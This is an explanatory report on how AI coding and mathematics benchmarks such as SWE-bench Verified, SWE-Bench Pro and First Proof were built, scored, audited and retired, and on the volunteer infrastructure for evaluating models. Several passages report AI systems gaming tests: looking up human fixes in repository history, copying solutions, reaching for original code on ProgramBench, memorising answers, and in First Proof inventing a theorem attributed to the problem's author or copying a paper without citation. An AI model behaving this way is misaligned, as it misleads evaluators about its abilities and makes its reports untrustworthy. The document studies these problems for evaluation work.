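Few people paid attention to SWE-bench for its first few months. Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap* attributes the later interest to Cognition, a start-up. Two weeks before launching its coding agent, Devin, Cognition emailed Yang to say it had a good score. It announced Devin in March 2024 with a new record on SWE-bench, and others raced to beat it.

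SWE-bench suited such a race. Its scoring is automatic and its data are public, so a company can get a result without hiring anyone to read code or asking permission. The tasks resemble work that customers pay for. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the benchmark's popularity, along with the room left for improvement and its testing of a whole agent, meaning the model together with its harness. Early scores were low, so each new model could show progress. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full set. The competition then continued because a lab that left out a score its rivals reported would have invited questions.

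OpenAI also used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities. The benchmark was one of the tests in the framework's category for models that can act on their own, so OpenAI needed scores that didn't understate what its models could do.

### OpenAI edits the test

OpenAI's staff found that models were failing some tasks because of flaws in the tasks themselves. One task was based on a user's report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a certain option. To pass the hidden test, the library had to issue a warning with the exact wording that its programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

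OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the clean-up. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for unclear issues and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that a reviewer rated 2 or higher on either measure. The reviewers flagged unclear issues in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. Many tasks had both faults, and the filter removed 68.3% of them overall. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

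GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. If the tasks that OpenAI removed had all been impossible, the score should have roughly tripled. The smaller rise implies that GPT-4o had been solving about 8% of the removed tasks. This fits OpenAI's view that the filter was probably too strict.

The Verified set was also easier because it had a smaller share of long tasks, apart from any gain in fairness. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 45 of the 500 Verified tasks (9%). OpenAI had included as many long tasks as it could, so long tasks evidently tended to have flaws. It found that scores had also risen among tasks of similar length, so removing bad tasks explained at least part of the increase.

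There is little sign that OpenAI used the clean-up to drop tasks its own model failed, though it could have. The reviewers rated the issues and the tests, and OpenAI published all their ratings and instructions, so anyone could check the selection. Jimenez and Yang co-wrote the announcement. The clean-up also helped OpenAI's competitors, and two months later an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on the new set.

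The choice of faults to look for raises more doubt. Both rating scales covered ways the benchmark might be unfair to a model. A reviewer who noticed that a bad solution could pass could report it only in a free-text box. OpenAI had a commercial interest in higher scores and a safety interest in not underestimating its models. Both gave it reason to remove tasks that were too strict, but little reason to look for tests that were too lenient.

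Later evidence suggests that leniency was a serious problem too. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't regard this result as a limit on what the agents can do, because they couldn't revise their work in response to criticism, as a human programmer would. But a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that a model can finish 60% of such jobs unaided.

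### Why the labs' scores stopped being comparable

Labs later reported "SWE-bench Verified" scores from different versions of the test. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. It dropped the planning tool for Claude 4 and ran all 500 tasks. Anthropic made further changes for later models, and OpenAI and Google made their own choices about how to run the test.

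| Models | Tasks | Attempts averaged | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | 4 | Not always described |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

Leaving out tasks is one of the more important differences, because it can change a score by several points. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. If those 23 are no harder than the rest, the score would stay at about 80%, but a reader who sees only the headline score can't tell whether they are harder.

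The number of attempts matters less than it seems if the lab averages them, because extra runs don't systematically raise or lower the average. For a model that solves about 80% of the tasks, the standard error from chance variation between runs is at most 1.8 points for a single run and at most 0.8 for an average of five.

Picking the best of several attempts does raise the score. According to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% with one attempt per problem and 70.3% when a ranking step chose among many parallel attempts. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers*, a product page, gave only the higher figure, though a customer using one attempt per problem should have expected the lower one. Anthropic did disclose its methods, but less prominently. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* showed the results in a bar chart and referred readers to an appendix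 for the set-up. Its *Introducing Claude 4* gave 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 in the text, then did the same.

Changes in reasoning settings and tools are the hardest to correct for, since nobody can work out their effect without running the model again. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had turned reasoning on and changed the number of runs between the two tests, so the comparison is almost no help in judging which model is the better programmer. The harness can greatly change the scores of weaker models. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

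Labs have defensible reasons for changing their set-ups. Some tasks won't run reliably on a given lab's machines, and a model may work best with the tools it trained on. The remedy is to publish a second score from a common set-up. The benchmark's authors do this on the SWE-bench website, where readers can compare models that all ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness with only a command line. They warn, however, that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports independent runs on the 484 tasks that work on Epoch AI's machines, though Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026.

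A public ranking also makes it easier to catch cheating, which outsiders can't detect when a lab publishes only a percentage. Yang's team accepted more than 300 entries and eventually required a full record of each run. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, discovered that some models had looked ahead in a project's stored history and found the human fix. Yang told Snorkel AI that many entrants hadn't reported this because they hadn't noticed it.

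### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores were all close to 80%. In February OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other labs to do the same. The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

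It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details of the solution that the issue never specified, such as the name of a function.
- In 26, they checked for extra features. One issue described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered two other bugs that the same pull request had fixed.
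- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything except those would score 83.6%. The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably and so would have missed any tests there that accept wrong solutions. Three reviewers had passed each of the 82 tasks in 2024. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that faults are much easier to spot when a reviewer can look at a capable model's failed attempt.

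OpenAI also argued that the benchmark was contaminated. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from text published after the fix.

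OpenAI looked for the same problem elsewhere by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the issue, the human fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. In the worst cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorised parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the details of the issue and the exact fix. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

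These examples prove that contamination exists, but OpenAI didn't publish a count of the affected tasks or an estimate of how many points memorization adds to a score. It says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not how much more likely. The evidence is strong enough that a gap of one or two points between leading models can't be treated as meaningful, but it doesn't show that a rise from 2% to 80% came mainly from memorization.

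The benchmark's design made some contamination almost inevitable. Test writers often put a marker called a canary string in their files so that labs can filter those files out of training data. The original code and fixes on GitHub have no such marker, and labs want that code for training. Jimenez and colleagues had planned for this in 2023 by making it easy to collect issues posted after a model was trained. But labs wanted a fixed set so they could compare new scores with old ones, and the same 500 tasks stayed in use for years. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of them.

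OpenAI had an obvious conflict of interest in retiring a test on which its competitors did well. But Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI's models were well behind the leaders on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, had stopped using SWE-bench long before, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Still, Latent Space treated OpenAI's announcement as decisive. Few others could have paid for the evidence, since the 2024 review alone required about 5,100 separate assessments.

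### What the authors answered

Latent Space reported in February that the original authors would consider the benchmark saturated, meaning too close to its maximum to separate the best models, only once scores reached 87–95%. By late April Anthropic had reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Ofir Press, one of the authors, wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the Verified set was now saturated, but that labs with lower scores still had room to improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that the team had newer ones ready.

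Other readers replied that this missed OpenAI's point about faulty tests and memorised answers. One noticed that Anthropic's score was hard to reconcile with the audit. A model that scores 93.9% fails about 30 tasks, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The model may have remembered the answers, or some of those tasks may be fairer than the reviewers thought, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what name a project would use.

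Results on related tests suggest that memorisation isn't the only explanation. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores rose from 80.8% to 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, from 77.8% to 87.3% on a version with nine programming languages, and from 27.1% to 59.0% on a version with images in its issues. A model that had only memorised the Verified set wouldn't have improved so much on the other two, although they also draw on public code.

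In June, Press (2026) rejected the claim that public data makes SWE-bench invalid, arguing that initial scores near 0% showed that models don't memorise the answers. This argument is good for the models of 2023, which had probably trained on much of the same code and still failed. It is weaker for models trained after SWE-bench became famous, when its tasks and solutions had spread across the web.

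### What came next

Scale AI, a data company, created SWE-Bench Pro and used the name without Yang's approval, though Yang later congratulated the creators. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, many of them longer than those in the Verified set. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used one harness for every model to make the comparison fair.

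OpenAI recommended the replacement for only a few months. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark again. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An outsider without a lab's budget had already come to a similar conclusion. The audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

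This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. About a quarter of the tasks had other faults that should make a correct solution fail, yet the best model failed fewer than a fifth of all tasks. Copying may partly explain this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' stored history, the same loophole that FAIR had found in SWE-bench.

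The labs no longer agree on a standard coding score. Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 after OpenAI stopped. For Mythos Preview, it also reported results on SWE-Bench Pro and other versions. OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew support for Pro. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, and has invested in privately written tests of its own, such as GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work. But outsiders can't audit private tasks the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

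Yang has moved on to ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild an entire program from scratch. The model can run the original program but can't see its code. The tests check only how the new program behaves, so a solution can't fail for using a different function name. When the benchmark came out in 2026, every leading model scored 0%. About a week later, GPT-5.5 became the first to solve one of the 200 tasks. Yang's team cut off internet access after a trial in which AI judges flagged up to 36% of strong models' runs for looking up the original code. The nine judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, and the team decided that a ban was easier to defend than judging each run.

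## Testing code and result records kept by volunteers

Labs' SWE-bench scores became hard to compare because each lab ran the test in its own way. Volunteers have worked on this problem for years. They first wrote testing code that anyone can use, and more recently they have been collecting published results in one public record, along with the settings used to produce them. Many outside evaluators and some labs depend on this shared code and data.

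### EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that can run many benchmarks on many kinds of model. Each benchmark has a configuration file that sets the wording of the instructions, how the program reads the model's answer and the scoring rule. A researcher who publishes that file and the harness's version number gives others most of what they need to repeat the test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this as having become a standard way to report results. EleutherAI says that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally.

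An argument in 2023 showed how much these details matter. Meta's LLaMA 65B had scored far worse on a public ranking that used the harness than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects with four possible answers to each question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the way three programs decided which answer a model had chosen:

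- MMLU's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D.
- HELM, a code library from Stanford University, required the model to produce the right letter, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
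|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

On MMLU, LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B in two of the testing programs but lost to it in EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI's own model, GPT-NeoX, scored highest in the harness, but small models from other groups also gained there, so this doesn't look like favouritism. Volunteers soon rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original.

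The format of the question can matter just as much, and no single format is fair to every model. Biderman and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 56.7% when the harness compared the probability of each answer's text, and 81.3% when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to pick a letter. GPT-NeoX's score fell from 38.0% with the first format to 26.6% with the second, which is close to guessing.

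EleutherAI still has to choose a default procedure for the harness. If the people who train models agree on one, EleutherAI adopts it, even over the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues explain that model trainers are harder to persuade than other evaluators, that they get to know new models first, and that many users will copy them anyway. Outsiders also have to follow a lab's procedure if they want to compare their results with those of a model they can't run. These reasons are sensible, but the policy gives labs some influence over tests that others write and run.

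The harness is also less useful for the labs' commercial models. Many multiple-choice tests use the probability the model assigns to each answer, which many labs' APIs don't provide. An outsider then has to either grade the model's written replies, which adds variation, or trust the lab's own score.

The contributors credited in the May 2026 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) include people at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Mistral AI, IBM and a securities firm. Twenty-six people contributed for the first time. But two people made 23 of the 59 listed changes. One was a newcomer, who made 13, and the other was Baber Abbasi, a long-standing maintainer, who made 10.

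Many of the changes to the testing code fixed faulty tests. The code for GPQA had been damaging answers that contained brackets, and the code for RACE, a reading test, had been leaving out the question. Shared code makes such mistakes harder to notice, because everyone who uses the same version gets the same wrong score.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The ranking in the LLaMA dispute was the Open LLM Leaderboard, which belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ran EleutherAI's harness using spare time on its own computers. Its *OpenEvals* reports more than 11,000 models tested since 2023. Small developers could have their models tested on the same terms as Meta's, at Hugging Face's expense.

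The leaderboard needed repeated fixes. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match its question format, including the characters that separated the parts of a question. By 2024 the best models also scored close to humans on the original benchmarks, and Hugging Face replaced those benchmarks with six harder ones. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, the change moved some models by as many as 59 places.

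In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its code had been rejecting correct answers to a mathematics benchmark because of their formatting, and it rescored 3,751 submissions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average benchmark score rose by 4.66 percentage points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. For small developers who had relied on their ranking, the correction could matter more than any improvement to their models.

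Hugging Face retired the leaderboard a month later. In a post on the site, burtenshaw listed other groups' rankings and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". He didn't say what had prompted the decision, but the burden on one company was clearly a factor. One user angrily pointed out that the recommended replacements mostly covered models from established providers, which left small developers with nowhere to compare their own. The user suggested charging for tests of large models, since they cost the most to run.

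Hugging Face's next attempt, Community Evals, came out in February 2026. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a decentralised system that links models to benchmark datasets and shows the history of each submitted score. This spreads the cost of evaluation over many people, but one organisation no longer runs every model with the same code, which was the old leaderboard's main strength.

### A common format for results

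If many people run the tests, readers need to know how each of them did it. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, aims to make this information available. Its public database, Every Eval Ever, started in February 2026.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard record for one run of an evaluation. The record includes the model tested, how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and whether a high score is good or bad. Another field shows whether the lab, an independent party or the contributor ran the test. Contributors report this themselves, and the field doesn't show who paid. An optional second file holds the model's answer to each question.

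Contributors don't have to fill in every field, because requiring this would have excluded most existing results. Conversion programs translate output from EleutherAI's harness, HELM and the British government's Inspect tool into the common format. Nobody can quietly change a record once the maintainers have accepted it. The database keeps conflicting results, so it includes both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, with the settings that explain the gap.

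By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that producing these results again would cost up to $370,000, even without the more expensive tests of agents and reasoning models. The collection is very unbalanced, as five companies made 23 of the 24 models that appear most often.

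### What Evaluation Cards found

A database this large is hard for most people to read, so the coalition built Evaluation Cards on top of it. The cards combine the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and flag gaps. They also show exactly what a score refers to. For example, a 99.4% score for GPT-5 on MATH covers only the advanced questions in a 500-question subset, and was reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

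To decide what a card should contain, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, chosen from 748 candidates, and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The abstract mentions 10 interviews and the body of the paper 12, and there is a similar small mismatch in the number of results (101,843 and 101,955). Each card has four signals:

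- reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings needed to run the test again, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply
- completeness: how many of 28 items of documentation are available for the benchmark
- provenance: who reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries
- comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed

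Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely check one source against another. Where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons.

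For 180 pairings that both labs and outsiders had reported, the study found that the labs' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Labs were the only source for 15.1% of pairings on agent benchmarks but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is mildly reassuring about safety tests, although some of those results may have only one outside report behind them.

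These figures describe what is in the database, not everything evaluators disclosed. A lab may give its settings in an appendix that nobody has copied into the record. Harnesses save settings automatically, so results converted from their output look better documented than scores copied from an announcement, which may explain part of the gap between outsiders and labs. The overall share also changes as people add results. On the live site, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, 78% of 134,652 results are missing at least one setting. Most results are clearly poorly documented, though the exact percentage means little.

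The 5% rule for comparability is also crude, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't account for chance. The cards give no overall grade, which is wise because so much of the evidence is missing.

### Inspect Evals and state money

The British government has paid for a similar collection of tests. UK AISI built Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations, and Inspect Evals is a library of benchmarks that work in it. The library began in May 2024 as a few examples. UK AISI officially launched it that November with "dozens of high quality open-source evaluations", according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. The partners were Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that later ran the project under contract, and Canada's Vector Institute.

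Government testers rely on the Inspect Evals library. The US institute CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the library's version. Arcadia Impact says METR and RAND also use the library.

Volunteers wrote much of the code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week groups in which one manager supervised five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan for adapting a published benchmark, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs and ran leading models to see whether the scores came within 5% of the published ones. The scores often fell outside that range, usually because the benchmark's creators had not reported settings such as the temperature.

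Small samples weakened this check. Contributors who couldn't afford a full run tested a random sample, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the questions. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions, the model's true score is 60%, and a volunteer tests 40 questions. The standard error is then about 7 percentage points, so correct code would fall outside a 5-point tolerance nearly half the time, and faulty code could easily fall within it. Abbas and colleagues recognise that small samples add noise and suggest choosing questions by difficulty or type instead of at random.

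In September 2025, staff at UK AISI and CAISI told the maintainers that they didn't fully trust the library's code and had to repeat the quality checks themselves. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was set up wrongly or a model had cheated. An update to a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from working.

There was little money for repairs. Arcadia Impact had asked UK AISI to pay for three full-time-equivalent staff, up from one and a half, but UK AISI offered £53,000 for September to November, enough for only 1.2. Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where chosen experts give away donors' money, and several of those experts provided it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

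In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. By then the library had more than 120, and checking them all in one package "was not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and list it in a register by submitting a short file that links to it. The maintainers ask for four technical features and run few quality checks, most of which can't block a submission. The change makes tests easier to share and stops one test from breaking another, but leaves more of the checking to users, who had already complained about having to do it.

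Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* also says that the library generally does not accept tests designed entirely by individuals, without outside publication or adoption. That saves reviewers' time but makes it harder for a new one-person benchmark to find its first users. Generality Labs, a new London nonprofit, now maintains the library. According to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, it accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance and asks everyone else to report problems and include a log of the failed run.

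### Who pays for the upkeep

Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Labs benefit from it directly. For example, Anthropic's Petri, a tool for testing hypotheses about how models behave, is on UK AISI's list of frameworks for Inspect. But the funders named for Inspect Evals are UK AISI, Open Philanthropy (which paid for coordinating the volunteers), and the donors on Manifund, with no labs among them.

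Companies also contribute. Hugging Face supplied the computers for the Open LLM Leaderboard and hosts the Every Eval Ever database, which IBM researchers help lead. Anthropic contributed Petri. Sanmi Koyejo, a senior author of the Evaluation Cards paper, discloses support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. But companies have more reason to add features they need than to check old tests. For example, the May 2026 version of EleutherAI's harness added support for NVIDIA's software and Intel's chips, while one newcomer did much of the bug fixing.

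Depending on one host is a separate problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, hesitated to adopt Inspect partly because it feared losing control over major design decisions. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it changed its mind because UK AISI's developers were responsive. That is a good reason to trust the current team, but a government can still change its priorities or budget. Open code offers some protection because anyone can copy it, and Reuel and colleagues invite others to run their own version of Evaluation Cards. But anyone who runs a copy also needs people to maintain it.

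The coalition offers companies formal partnerships and offers significant contributors co-authorship of its papers, which has some value to academics. Abbas and colleagues propose a trusted database of past runs so that organisations don't keep paying for the same test, and Every Eval Ever is similar. Automated checks can take over some reviewing, and Inspect Evals already uses a language model for a first look at proposed changes.

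Paying more maintainers would help most with the repairs that nobody volunteers for. Three full-time staff for Inspect Evals would cost about £360,000 a year at the rates in Arcadia Impact's appeal, which is trivial for a large lab. Paying maintainers directly would give labs influence over the code that outsiders use to test them. Instead, several labs could pay into a fund that an independent body controls, and commit for long enough that no single lab could threaten the project by leaving.

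## First Proof, mathematicians who run their own test

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove unpublished results from current mathematical research. University mathematicians collect the problems, and since the second round they have also run the systems and organised the grading. Unlike a multiple-choice answer or a bug fix, a written proof needs an expert reader, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Such readers are scarce and their time costs money. Some of that money now comes from the labs whose models First Proof tests.

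### Ten problems and no budget

Eleven mathematicians released the first batch of ten problems on 5 February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) draws most of them from lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. Each problem had a proof of roughly five pages or less that the group believed had never appeared in public. The group posted the proofs encrypted and gave everyone about a week to try the problems with any AI system. Unpublished problems largely avoid the contamination that damaged SWE-bench Verified, but each can be used only once, and a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year.

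The group had no funding for the project, and none of its members worked or consulted for AI companies during it. They set no grading scheme and said that ten problems were too few to count as a benchmark. In their own trials, public models wrote confident proofs of all ten, of which two were correct. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. An archived copy of one author's website had a proof sketch for another problem, but the models still failed to complete the proof.

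OpenAI and Google did much better with their own systems. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) counted five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia as of March, together covering as many as eight problems. The organisers and outsiders had solved three problems between them using public models.

Nobody outside the two companies could tell how much people had contributed to these proofs. The rules forbade mathematical help, but OpenAI said its in-house models had worked with "expert feedback". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Google said that Aletheia had received no human help, but outsiders could not check this. The labs' lead over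 the public could therefore have come from better unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed human input.

It was also hard to establish which proofs were right. OpenAI's chief scientist thought six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Experts disagreed about one of Google's six. Some AI proofs cited a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or had a crucial mistake buried in a long calculation. First Proof had only a public message board for settling these questions. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, participants Armstrong, Kempe and Munos listed their own two solutions as still "under audit" after the challenge had ended.

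### Running and grading the second batch

For the second batch, the organisers set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and ran everything themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that needed an unusual idea and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors wrote out the proof, and another expert checked it. Contributors also registered a statement in advance saying what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. This made it difficult to decide afterwards that a problem had been easy just because a machine had solved it.

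Contributors could show their problems to AI systems only under zero data retention, meaning that the company running the model does not store the queries. By the organisers' reading, Google had kept queries for three days and OpenAI for 30 during the first batch. In late April the contributors tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper that made it easy. The models solved none of the final ten in these trials. Because of this screening, a score of six out of ten does not estimate the share of all lemmas that AI can prove. A random sample would probably have included easier ones.

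The contributors also promised not to take jobs or consulting work with AI companies while contributing, and at least from March to September 2026. The promise removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but only for a few months. Abouzaid and colleagues mention no similar promise by the referees.

Companies and academic teams could enter any system that used only publicly available models. Teams from three universities entered harnesses, which in this test were programs that called one or more models many times, checked the drafts and tried again. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. Every entrant had to let First Proof publish its code, answers and logs.

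First Proof ran each system on a freshly rented computer in its own cloud account. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. The systems could send requests to the labs' models and download papers, but only First Proof's operator could connect to the computers. This ruled out the coaching that had cast doubt on the first batch's results. The models still ran on the companies' servers, so a lab could in theory have interfered with its own model, though nothing suggests that any did. The organisers call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed".

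Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the answers, which the editors had labelled with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three specialists read each answer and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees were to pass an answer with a mathematical gap only if they would trust a competent mathematician to repair the gap without a further check. A correct, comprehensible proof had to receive at least a minor revisions rating, however bad its writing or citations.

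The review was only partly blind. The problems' authors suggested the referees, and one referee for problem 2 was evidently its author, since the referee complained that an answer had failed to cite "mine". The four editors, who turned the reports into a single verdict, knew which system had written which answer. But First Proof published the referee reports and the editors' reasoning, so anyone can check whether a verdict follows from the reports.

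### What the referees found

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless.

| System | Entered by | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
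| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's API kept returning errors until the harness stopped retrying. The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted parts of its run.

The table also gives little reason to pay for a harness. UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as plain ChatGPT, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better, but ten problems are too few to establish by how much. On the nine problems that both it and ChatGPT answered, ProofCouncil passed every problem that ChatGPT passed, plus two more. If the two systems were equally good, two differences would still both favour the same system half the time.

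The reports are more informative than the totals. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on random processes, used a new approach that impressed the referees. The problem's authors had needed four to five weeks to find their own proof. On problem 4, a geometry question, ChatGPT invented a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. On problem 2, ProofCouncil followed a published paper line by line in places, including the labels in the argument, without citing it. That answer still passed because the grading put correctness first.

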